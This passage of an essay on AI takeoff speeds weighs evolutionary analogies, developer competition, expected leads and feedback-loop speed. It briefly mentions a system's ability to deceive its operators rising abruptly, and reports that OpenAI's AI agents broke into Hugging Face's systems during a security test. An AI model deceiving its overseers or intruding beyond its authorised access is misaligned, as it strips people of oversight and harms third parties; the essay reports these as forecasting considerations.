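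The two methods therefore differ less in practice than they seem to. A structural criterion is a claim about a mechanism, which the forecaster then checks against past cases. If several classes still look reasonable, the forecaster can give each some weight instead of picking one.

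## What the process optimises for

The target of an optimising process is the quantity it selects for. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while a manufacturer keeps the designs that sell. Christiano thinks this difference explains why humans rose so abruptly and why AI probably won't.

### Christiano's argument

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something powerful normally has much of the same effect. Chimpanzees seem to be an exception, because they are closely related to humans but have had far less effect on the world. Christiano's explanation is that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing technology, doing science or passing on knowledge, so natural selection barely favoured these abilities. Some fairly simple change might have made chimpanzees far better at them, and it could have gone unused for millions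 of years. But the abilities that selection favours change along with a species and its surroundings, sometimes quickly. Once technology and shared knowledge began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, selection could favour these abilities strongly for the first time.

Christiano generalises from this that a process improves smoothly at whatever it selects for, but its products can change abruptly in other respects. He says the neglected features of ordinary technologies change rapidly all the time. AI developers will select for usefulness throughout, so usefulness should improve smoothly. On this view, the human jump happened because evolution's target changed, and AI development as a whole won't have such a change.

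Christiano argues that natural selection can't look ahead to the skills that will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, so an ape that teaches its neighbours a technique may help the group a great deal and gain almost nothing itself. This is his answer to the objection that evolution has always had the same target, fitness, and that humans have done extremely well by it.

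AI Impacts points out that if Christiano is right, early humans needn't have been far ahead of other apes at the things evolution did select for, such as getting on physically and socially in the short term. It would also follow that someone who bred apes for humanlike success would probably have got animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat worse at everything.

Studies of wild chimpanzees give some support to the first of these claims. *Chimpanzee material culture* describes the technological gap between chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers as "surprisingly narrow", at least for getting food. But the same study makes it harder to say that selection ignored technology. Different chimpanzee communities have different sets of tools, and some of the differences are probably customs. The University of Oxford's *Research into chimpanzee ‘engineers’ has implications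 for understanding human technological evolution* describes chimpanzees using thin probes to fish termites, a good source of energy, fat and protein, out of their mounds. A chimpanzee that was better with tools presumably ate better. Christiano claims only that chimpanzee evolution wasn't *primarily* selecting for technology. That is still plausible, but it makes the change in what evolution selected for a matter of degree, and nobody knows how large the change was.

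### Yudkowsky's inference from the fossil record

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses human evolution to answer a different question, whether intelligence gets harder to improve as it increases. If each gain were much harder to achieve than the last, an AI that improved itself would soon slow down. He argues that the fossil record is evidence against such steeply diminishing returns. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. If returns had diminished steeply, the second stage should have taken far longer than the first.

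Suppose engineers need eighty years to build an AI with the abilities of *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky would be astonished if they then needed another ninety to match our abilities, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to produce modern humans.

His second argument is based on brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If better neural algorithms had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with less energy, their brains should have shrunk. Their brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used.

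The argument from dates measures the amount of selection in years, which works only if selection for intelligence was about equally strong throughout. If it was, the second stage took 56% as much selection as the first (1.8 ÷ 3.2). If selection for intelligence was ten times as strong in the second stage, that stage took 5.6 times as much selection as the first. The same dates could therefore fit a process that was getting either easier or harder.

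Yudkowsky knows this, and he concedes that selection on brains almost certainly increased. Competition between humans depends much more on who has the better brain than competition between scorpions does. But he thinks there are limits to how far this can rescue diminishing returns. A mutation that raises its bearers' reproduction by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole species, and spreading takes about

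2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s* generations

where *N* is the size of the population. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If improvements to the brain had brought smaller and smaller benefits, evolution would have slowed to a crawl, and it evidently didn't. Yudkowsky allows one exception, since mates who prefer the cleverest partner can make a tiny difference in intelligence count for a lot.

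He also argues that even strong selection can't build complicated new machinery quickly. A gene that helps only in combination with another gene gives no advantage until the other is common, so interdependent changes have to spread one after another. He thinks this is why our brains still look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains after a few hundred thousand generations of possibly intense selection.

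These arguments put Yudkowsky closer to Christiano than their later disagreement suggests. Yudkowsky writes that if selection was stronger, the gap between chimpanzees and humans would be a proportionate return on a lot of selection rather than a huge return on a little. Christiano believes roughly the same. The 2013 paper gives a good reason to think intelligence doesn't become much harder to improve around the human level, which bears on how fast AI will progress, but much less reason to expect a jump.

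The similarity of human and chimpanzee brains is better evidence for Yudkowsky's later claim that a small change of design can unlock a huge range of abilities, because that claim doesn't depend on steady selection. Christiano doesn't dispute the claim, since he also thinks simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at technology. They mainly disagree about whether AI developers would find such changes early, while the changes are still worth little, or late and all at once.

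### Why other animals have so little culture

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined this point in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He concentrated on the ability to accumulate culture, since absorbing other people's knowledge is such a large part of intellectual work. He asked two questions and put rough probabilities on them:

- Are there simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture? (50%)
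- Will humans continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems? (30%)

The first question comes from a puzzle about animals. Chimpanzees have good memories and social skills, and parrots can pronounce words, but no animal other than us has anything close to a language. Ngo considers three explanations.

Ngo gives a 45% probability to the idea that natural selection didn't favour cultural skills directly. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and a listener has to worry about being deceived, so the first animals with a little of it might gain nothing. He has some doubt about this argument, because altruism in animals faces the same difficulty and seems to have started among relatives and spread from there. But he finds it quite plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

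He gives 40% to the idea that advanced cultural skills aren't much use until an animal's other abilities are nearly human. For example, culture may become far more valuable once animals copy one another accurately enough, or once they live in larger groups. He gives the remaining 15% to the idea that cultural skills are too complex for an animal to evolve until it has strong general abilities. A human infant's ability to learn language might depend on earlier selection for general intelligence.

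Only the 45% explanation supports Christiano. Under the other two, which total 55%, the abruptness comes from the problem itself. Even a developer who had selected for usefulness all along would get little benefit from the equivalent of culture until the other abilities were in place, and then might get a great deal quickly.

Ngo's first question confused some readers. One pointed out that some simple changes must have improved chimpanzees, since otherwise we wouldn't exist. Ngo then restated the question as a thought experiment. Suppose someone bred monkeys until they produced a technological civilisation, always choosing the ones that seemed to be making the most progress towards it. Would their progress be much smoother than ours was? Christiano would say yes, and Ngo leaned slightly towards no. This version separates the effect of the selection target from the effect of the problem better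 than the original question did.

### Whether researchers could make the same mistake

Even if evolution's jump did come from a neglected ability, AI researchers might neglect something too. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons* in 1969, the field dismissed the potential of neural networks, which today's AI depends on. Ngo worries about an overhang, unused potential that builds up until one missing piece releases it all at once. Computing power keeps getting cheaper while researchers look in the wrong direction, perhaps for years.

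The effect of ideas arriving irregularly depends on how ideas and computing power combine. If they are substitutes, so that more of one reduces the need for the other, steady growth in computing power will smooth out progress. If they are complements, the later an idea arrives, the larger the jump it produces. An idea that would have doubled performance on the computers of 1990 might multiply it a hundredfold on much bigger ones. Ngo tentatively guesses that AI has moved from substitutes to complements, because researchers now use ideas mainly to get more out of computing power. He therefore thinks that technology in general is a slightly misleading comparison, and that forecasters should look at fields where a vital resource became exponentially cheaper, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing.

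AI Impacts answers part of this by arguing that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time their systems reached any given level, because adding hardware is an easy way to improve. But it makes an exception for cases where something else changes suddenly, such as the discovery of a new algorithm, and that is the case Ngo has in mind.

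Ngo also makes a point that supports Christiano's view. People can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so an AI that does only part of a job can still be worth a lot of money, whereas an animal has to do everything it needs to survive. This may be the best reason to expect AI to have useful intermediate stages that evolution lacked.

Christiano's reply needs a yes to both questions. One reader multiplied Ngo's probabilities for them, 0.5 and 0.3, to get a 15% chance that the reply holds and an 85% chance that it fails, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden takeoff. Ngo said that his essay was a rebuttal of a rebuttal of one piece of evidence for the original claim, and that such an indirect argument can't change the conclusion much. The multiplication also treats the two questions as independent, while Ngo considers them closely related. And if Christiano's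 reply does fail, this only restores the evidence from human evolution, which is a single, biased case.

### The target or the optimiser's skill

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that Ngo's second question missed the point. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argued that the target matters, however good or bad the optimiser is. Even if AI researchers searched as clumsily as evolution, Shah would expect continuous progress if they kept judging systems by their usefulness. He found it odd to expect more jumps from worse researchers, since jumps often come from deep understanding, as nuclear weapons did.

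He compared evolution to a physics student who needs abstract algebra and learns it quickly because physics involves so much mathematics. On a graph, the student's skill in algebra would leap suddenly while their skill in physics rose steadily. It would be strange to say that the student had been trying to learn algebra for years and doing it badly.

Ngo replied that culture is eventually very good for fitness, so one can describe evolution either as not selecting for culture or as selecting badly for fitness. Shah thought the second description was of little use for prediction. He wanted to drop words like "trying" and "dumb" and ask only what selection favoured. By that test, if a monkey born with slightly more capacity for culture would not have had more children, evolution wasn't selecting for culture, whatever happened later.

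Shah's version is more useful, because people can investigate what a process rewards but can't easily measure how skilful it is. It doesn't remove the danger of an overhang, though, because a steady target makes a jump less likely without ruling it out. Armies had wanted more powerful explosives for centuries before 1945, and nuclear weapons were still a jump. Ngo's researchers could likewise be selecting for usefulness the whole time without anyone trying the idea that would increase it most.

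*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* takes the opposing case further. It treats all possible designs as points on a landscape, where height is how good a design is. Evolution and the usual methods of training AI both move across this landscape in small steps based only on nearby points, so they can produce an abrupt change only if the landscape has a cliff. A process that always climbs the steepest slope is more likely to reach a cliff than one that wanders, so selecting directly for intelligence might make a jump more likely.

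A commenter answered that evolution may have started to consistently favour intelligence only recently. Intelligence could then have increased steadily, though fast by evolutionary standards, without a sudden jump. Human evolution fits either account, so the essay's conclusion that it is only weak evidence for a jump seems fair.

### What AI developers select for

Christiano's argument depends on AI developers selecting for usefulness throughout, but a modern language model goes through several kinds of selection, and only the last comes close to selecting for usefulness.

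Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Other abilities develop only to the extent that they help with prediction or arise as by-products. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. This stage rewards what someone can grade, which is closer to usefulness in programming than in choosing research questions.

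Finally, developers decide which models to release and which methods to keep, and customers decide which products to pay for, so usefulness is a fair description of the target. Christiano admits that an individual training run can shift suddenly from ignoring an ability to favouring it, but he says this doesn't happen across the whole field. Ngo agrees that such shifts haven't been a problem for the field so far, but he expects them to become one as systems grow more general, because developers will often be unable to specify which abilities they want. They may also struggle to give good feedback or set up the right training tasks. He thinks they might then train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over.

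Ngo cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example of this kind of hope. OpenAI trained it to predict text, and it also learned to do some arithmetic. The largest version added two-digit numbers almost without error, while the next largest, about one-thirteenth the size, was right only about half the time. This fits Christiano's rule well, since text prediction improved fairly smoothly as models grew, and the leap came in a by-product skill. But it also shows that training can produce abilities that the designers didn't select for.

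Another possible case is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Some people claim it was a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system. AI Impacts hadn't investigated the claim, and asked whether anyone had put much effort into that ability before. If nobody had, the jump would be in a neglected quantity, which is where Christiano expects jumps. AI Impacts also imagines a self-driving car that must be good at everything before it is legal on the road. By then it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer even though the cars had improved gradually.

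These by-products make it harder to use Christiano's argument to forecast danger. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* notes that people in this debate sometimes measure progress by economic output and sometimes by how easily an AI could dominate the world. Almost all customer demand is for the first. A system's usefulness could therefore improve smoothly while, for example, its ability to deceive its operators increases abruptly.

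The ability to do AI research is a harder case. In 2025 and 2026, leading laboratories openly made automating that research one of their goals. If they do select for it, the ability that could most affect takeoff has become a target, and Christiano's rule predicts that it will improve smoothly from now on. But he thinks a change of target produced the rapid rise of humans, so an ability that developers had neglected could also improve very fast once they started selecting for it. How fast depends on how neglected it was. Developers had been training models to write code for years because customers pay for it, and code is a large part of AI research, so there is probably less to catch up on than there was for our ancestors. The parts of research that are hard to grade, such as choosing a promising direction, may have been neglected more.

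### How to score the criterion

Once a forecaster has chosen a quantity, such as the share of software tasks that an AI can complete, the next step is to find out what developers were selecting for before the results came in. The best evidence is what the training rewarded, which tests the developers ran before each release, and what customers paid for. Public statements are weaker evidence, since a company can announce a goal long before it changes how it trains its models.

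If, over many generations of systems, developers have selected for the quantity being forecast, this criterion favours the technology comparison. If the quantity is a by-product, the criterion gives no reason to expect smooth progress. If developers began targeting it only recently, the forecaster should expect a burst of fast progress, though it may not be large enough to count as a discontinuity.

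A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. In the AI Impacts study of technology, trends in side features averaged about fourteen times as many jumps as the trends closest to a product's purpose, though the sample was small and uneven. For a long-standing target, the data seem to support a ratio of at most about three in favour of gradual progress. Someone who initially gave a jump a 20% chance (odds of one to four) would then lower it to about 8% (odds of one to twelve).

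The criterion is easy to abuse because "usefulness" can cover almost anything. A gradualist can say that an ability was the target if it improves smoothly, and that it wasn't if it jumps. Neither claim means anything if the forecaster chose the label after seeing the graph. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* warns against a related mistake in explaining human evolution, which is to pick a trait that makes modern humans unusual and assume that it caused our success. Chihuahuas are more loyal and harmless than wolves, but that doesn't mean their ancestors had hidden loyalty waiting to be released.

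People who expect a sudden takeoff can make the same mistake in reverse by calling every surprising ability an accident, even if developers had tested for it in each earlier version. Before looking at the results, each side should be able to name a gain that would count as a jump in what the process optimises for.

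## How many developers compete and how hard they try

A steady goal doesn't guarantee steady progress, because someone also has to be looking for improvements. Readers wanted cheaper books long before anyone in Europe printed one. By one rough estimate, when the printing press arrived, Europe was making 50,000 manuscripts a year with the equivalent of about 25,000 full-time scribes. Very few people were looking for a better method.

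Christiano's distinction between crowded and neglected fields rests on the following reasoning. Most inventions combine many smaller ones, and they usually work, though badly, without some of them. If many well-funded rivals are looking for improvements, one of them will probably use each small improvement as soon as it is profitable, and the others will copy it. Suppose five improvements are available and each makes a product 10% better. With many rivals, buyers would see five separate 10% improvements, whereas a lone inventor who worked in private until all five were ready would show them a single 61% improvement.

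It is plausible that trends jump less when people put more effort into them, but the evidence is thin, and Grace lists it as an open question. AI Impacts guessed at the effort behind records for crossing the Atlantic, on a scale from one to five. It measured a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of messages when Columbus made his second voyage, and scored the effort before the voyage at one because nobody had been trying. But it scored the effort before the 1858 telegraph cable at four, and the cable made an even larger jump.

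The telegraph also shows how hard it is to count competitors. Many shipping companies were trying to cross the Atlantic faster, but one businessman, Cyrus Field, led all five attempts to lay a cable. Whether the field was crowded or neglected depends on whether shipping companies count as competitors. Grace thinks Field's persistence may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years.

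### The Wright brothers

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Ohio, worked in one of these neglected fields. They learned from earlier experimenters such as the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. Within a few years they tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built an engine light enough for flight and worked out how to control an aircraft. In a crowded field, different people would probably have made and demonstrated these advances separately.

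The Wrights did have a rival with far more money, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. The US War Department gave him $50,000, but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew in December 1903. Nobody else made a comparable public flight until Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906, almost three years later.

The Wrights' long lead gave them very little power, because their first aircraft flew only hundreds of feet. This may be typical of inventions from neglected fields. If many people had expected the first aeroplane to be worth a fortune, more would have tried to build one. People expect AI to be worth a fortune, so the Wright brothers are a poor model for AI development, unless the decisive advance comes from a method the big developers are ignoring.

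### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, was a sudden, large effort. Most physicists did not think such a bomb plausible until around 1939. The essay *reflections on making the atomic bomb* puts the cost at $2 billion, almost 1% of a year's American output, and the workforce at more than 100,000. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent the project thousands of tons of silver.

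Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, guesses that the money spent on the Manhattan Project mostly changed the date of the jump in explosive power, rather than causing it. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and a bomb needs a critical mass of fuel to explode at all. So even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on them every year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then very powerful ones. About half of the project's cost went on enriching uranium by several methods at once, which makes sense for a government that is paying to finish sooner.

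A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, a later American weapon with the force of about ten tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

Grace also considers whether the jump caused the spending. If a shop sells toothpaste only in large buckets, people who would have preferred a small tube will buy a bucket. In the same way, a government that can't buy a slightly better bomb may pay for an enormously better one. So a surge of effort can be a sign that the people paying for it already expect a jump.

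The bomb was much less impressive in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that by 1946 an extra bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or about $111,000 including the cost of the whole project. A ton of actual TNT cost about $10,400. These are rough estimates, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Still, rivals competing on price would have had no reason to build nuclear weapons in 1945. The competition mechanism gives us more reason to expect smooth progress in what buyers get for their money than in any one technical feature.

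### How long a lead to expect

A lead is the time by which the most advanced developer is ahead of the next. A simple model shows how it depends on the number of developers. Suppose that *N* developers are trying to build the same system, and that each needs a random time averaging 36 months, independent of the others. Suppose also that these times are exponentially distributed, so a developer that hasn't succeeded yet has the same chance of succeeding next month however long it has been working.

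On average, the first success comes after 36 ÷ *N* months. At that point *N* − 1 developers are still trying, and their past work makes no difference to how long they will need. The average wait for the next success is therefore:

expected lead = 36 ÷ (*N* − 1) months

| Developers | Average wait for the first success | Expected lead | Chance of a lead over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 months | 36 months | 72% |
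| 5 | 7.2 months | 9 months | 26% |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 4 months | 5% |

Most of the benefit of adding rivals comes from the first few. Going from two developers to five cuts the expected lead by 27 months, and adding five more developers cuts it by only another 5 months.

The number of developers is a good measure of competition only if the developers are comparable. If one strong developer has nine rivals who each need 360 months on average, and the strong one succeeds first, its expected lead is 360 ÷ 9, or 40 months. That is slightly longer than its expected lead over a single equally strong rival. Ord (2022) describes the scientific, engineering and political requirements for an atomic bomb and gives many examples of countries that failed to meet them. Counting every interested country would therefore have exaggerated the competition. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August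 1949, four years after the Americans, with the help of spies and a copied design.

Shared methods also make developers less independent. Suppose that 24 of the 36 months are spent waiting for a discovery that then becomes available to everyone, and only the remaining 12 differ between developers. With five developers, the expected lead falls from nine months to three. But adding developers can't bring the gains that depend on the shared discovery until it arrives. If all the developers overlook the same thing, the overhang that Ngo worries about can build up even in a crowded field, and several companies may then release it within weeks of one another.

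The exponential assumption is also unrealistic, since experience usually helps. Economists often use it in models of patent races because it keeps the mathematics simple, as in Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). The general pattern matters more than the exact months.

### Why a short lead can go with a large jump

The formula has no term for how much better the new system is than the old one. If ten countries had raced to build an atomic bomb, they might have finished within months of each other, but the first bomb would still have been thousands of times as powerful as TNT.

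The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a good example because several teams were competing for a large prize offered by the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper. The winners crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liners, which is the 351-year jump in the AI Impacts table. According to Grace, aeroplanes had been improving in speed and range for years, but none of that counted towards the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The Wrights' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles per hour, so if it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships.

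Competition improved aircraft steadily, but the crossing record jumped once their range reached the distance required. That range had been improving in public, so anyone watching it could have seen the jump coming. A forecaster should look for such thresholds separately and not assume that competition will smooth them out.

Racing does have another effect that tends to make progress smoother. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022) finds that the first version of a new technology is nearly always of little practical use. A team that wants to be first will build the crudest thing that works. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser partly because his competitors were working on more practical designs that were much harder to get right. His first laser didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication.

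Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception Korzekwa knows of. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret, and with very little fissile material to spare, so its engineers solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks a multi-billion-dollar government effort could do the same with AI, producing a first version that is already dangerous. He describes his patterns as impressions and estimates about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

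### What the history of invention shows

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. In about a fifth of the cases, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were at least ten years apart.

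In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the legal scholar Mark Lemley reviewed the histories of famous inventions and concluded that two or more teams arrived at almost all of them at roughly the same time. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

Simultaneous invention is evidence about overhangs as well as leads. If several teams succeed at once, the last ingredient they needed had probably become available shortly before, so the gain hadn't gone unused for long. But Merton collected cases where more than one person had succeeded, and Lemley studied famous inventions, so neither could easily count the inventions that were possible for fifty years before anyone thought of them.

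Rivals also need a reason to try hard, and more competition doesn't always give them one. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues studied 311 British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argue that companies at a similar technical level innovate to get ahead of one another, while a company far behind may not bother because it expects so little profit from catching up. Aamir Hashmi repeated the study with American data in 2013 and found a mildly negative relationship, so the pattern may not be general.

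Studies of particular races also have conflicting results. Josh Lerner found in 1997 that among makers of computer disk drives, companies behind the leader were the most likely to innovate. Using detailed records from ten drug companies, Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson found in 1994 that a company's research spending was only weakly related to its rivals' spending. The companies mostly invested according to their own strengths and the scientific opportunities they saw.

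For AI, the British result would suggest that a few companies close together will push harder than a leader with many distant followers. It provides no direct evidence about jumps, since a count of patents doesn't show how far ahead of trend each patent was.

### Evolution had competitors too

Any ape population contains thousands of individuals competing for food and mates, far more than there are AI developers. If the number of competitors alone made progress smooth, evolution should have been smoother than almost any industry. The difference between the two cases must therefore have another cause.

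Part of the difference is how much effort goes toward the target, which is Christiano's point about what evolution selected for. A forecaster who has already accounted for that point would be double-counting it by including it here.

The other part of this criterion is copying. An engineer can read a rival's paper, take apart its product or hire its staff, and useful inventions from two rival companies can end up in the same product within months. An ape can pass a useful new gene only to its descendants, so other species can't get it. Yudkowsky's gene with a 3% advantage would need about 22,000 years to spread, at 25 years a generation. Copying therefore lets many small gains add up in public, and it seems to be the part that the target doesn't already cover.

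I would give competition a smaller likelihood ratio than I would give a long-standing target, perhaps 1.5 in favour of gradual progress, because the transatlantic flight and the telegraph suggest that jumps happen in busy fields too. If the chance of a jump had already been lowered to 8%, this would lower it to about 5%.

### AI developers from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for about a year no rival had a clearly better model. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Leads have since become much shorter. On 7 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 points, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. About two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored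 58.

A proper measure would be the median time a leader stays at the top of a fixed test, counting every change of leader. The result will depend on the test and will miss any better systems that companies have not released.

Open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, show how long an advantage stays exclusive. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In 2025 Epoch estimated an average lag of about three months on its own combined index. Both figures measure the time taken to match a score, which an open model can do without matching the closed model at everything else.

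Rising costs, however, limit the number of developers. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Few companies can pay that repeatedly. If only three are left when AI approaches human ability, the formula gives an expected lead of 18 months, compared with four months for ten developers.

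The same spending makes it harder for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to come as a surprise. That project took about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned investment this year equals more than 2% of American output, although some of it is for purposes other than AI or for use in other countries.

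A government could still concentrate far more money on one training run. If the computing power in the largest runs normally grows fourfold each year, a government that used 100 times as much as the leading company would be about 3.3 years ahead of trend (log 100 ÷ log 4). That would be a very large advantage over rivals, but well short of even a moderate discontinuity. This estimate assumes that the government could get the chips.

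### Pausing and pacing

The formula assumes that developers work independently, and in 2026 some of them began to question whether they should. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. In September, OpenAI paused training its latest models, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

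These companies acted separately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and proposed that the industry coordinate the speed of progress, with outside evaluators inside the companies and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

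If one company pauses while the others continue, its lead shrinks or disappears, and the overall trend barely changes. If all the leading companies stopped large training runs for a year while chip production and research on methods continued, no one would be left to build each small improvement into a new system as it appeared. The first systems after the pause could then combine a year's worth of improvements. AI Impacts wouldn't count this as a discontinuity if the new systems only returned to the old trend, but the people testing them would face a bigger step than usual from one system to the next.

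An agreement can avoid much of this by limiting the size of each step as well as its timing. If companies had to release or test a system at every doubling of computing power, for example, they would still move through the levels in between, only more slowly. A forecaster should therefore read an agreement's terms before changing the likelihood ratio. A joint halt to training with no limit on what follows would remove most of the reason for a ratio above one.

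## How fast each round of trial and feedback is

If AI companies agree to release new models more slowly, their researchers can still test ideas as quickly as before. Any claim about the speed of feedback in AI therefore has to specify the kind of feedback.

In each feedback round, a process produces a variant, tests it, and keeps or drops it. The usual argument is that quick rounds make progress smoother by allowing smaller steps. A round took about 25 years in human evolution, while it may take an engineer an afternoon.

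### Three rounds, one inside another

The shortest round in AI is a training step. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures its errors and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce those errors. Meta planned 1.2 million steps for the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The training took about 31 million chip-hours on roughly 16,000 chips, or around 80 days, so each step lasted five or six seconds. A training step fits the definition only loosely, because the program calculates which way to move the numbers instead of producing rival variants and dropping the worse ones.

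An experiment is a full round of trial and feedback. A researcher changes something about the design or training, trains a model and compares it with an unchanged one. Small experiments can be quick. Volunteers competing to match a copy of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model on eight chips cut the training time from 45 minutes in 2024 to about three in 2025. But a change that helps a small model may fail in a large one, so developers repeat promising trials at larger sizes, which can take weeks. OpenAI reported that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Where such predictions work, small experiments can replace large ones.

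The longest round is a model generation, in which a company combines what it has learned from many experiments, trains a new model, releases it and finds out how people use it. OpenAI took 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, another 29 to GPT-5 and another 13 to GPT-6 Astra, with many smaller releases in between. Between March 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic released a new strongest model about every two to eight months.

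The time between model releases doesn't show how long a round of trial and feedback lasts. A company with four overlapping projects can release a model every three months even if each project takes a year.

### Counting rounds in evolution and engineering

| Process | One round | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | One generation | 25 years |
| Medicine | A drug, from discovery to approval | 10 to 15 years |
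| Aircraft | Boeing 787, from launch to first passengers | 7.5 years |
| AI chips | Nvidia's Hopper design to its successor, Blackwell | 2 years |
| AI models | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months |
| AI experiments | Small test on eight chips | 3 minutes |
| AI training | One step for Meta's largest Llama 3 model | 5 to 6 seconds |

Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. Estimates of the date vary, so the number could be between 220,000 and 320,000. Boeing, by comparison, has put eight families of jet airliner of its own design into service since 1958. If many small rounds were enough to make progress smooth, human evolution should have been far smoother than aviation.

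Rounds in engineering and evolution also differ less in length than people tend to assume. A drug company waits about half a human generation to learn whether a new compound succeeds. It does much better per round than evolution because chemists choose which compounds to make, run shorter tests along the way and record why compounds failed.

Each generation of a species also tests many variants at once. A population of 10,000 apes contains 10,000 slightly different animals, whereas a company can afford to train only a few of its largest models. Testing more variants per round widens the search, while running more rounds allows more improvements to build on one another.

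### How much one generation can fix

A species' capacity to reproduce limits how quickly natural selection can change it. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that a species can replace one gene with a better version about every 300 generations. That would allow about 800 replacements in the human line since it split from the chimpanzee line.

Later researchers measured the limit in bits. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky gives the example of two parents who have sixteen children, only two of whom survive to breed. Selection has picked one in eight, which is three bits. He argued that mammals can gain no more than about one bit per generation. But *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, a later summary of his essay, reports that computer simulations did not support the argument.

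Published estimates differ enormously. In 1961 Motoo Kimura, another geneticist, put the gain at about 0.29 bits per generation, which would give the human line some 70,000 bits since the split, or about nine kilobytes. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay calculated that a population that reproduces asexually can gain about one bit per generation, while one that reproduces sexually can gain roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is 10,000 bits per generation, enough to reach Kimura's total in seven generations. MacKay assumed that each gene adds to fitness independently of the others, which is not true of real animals.

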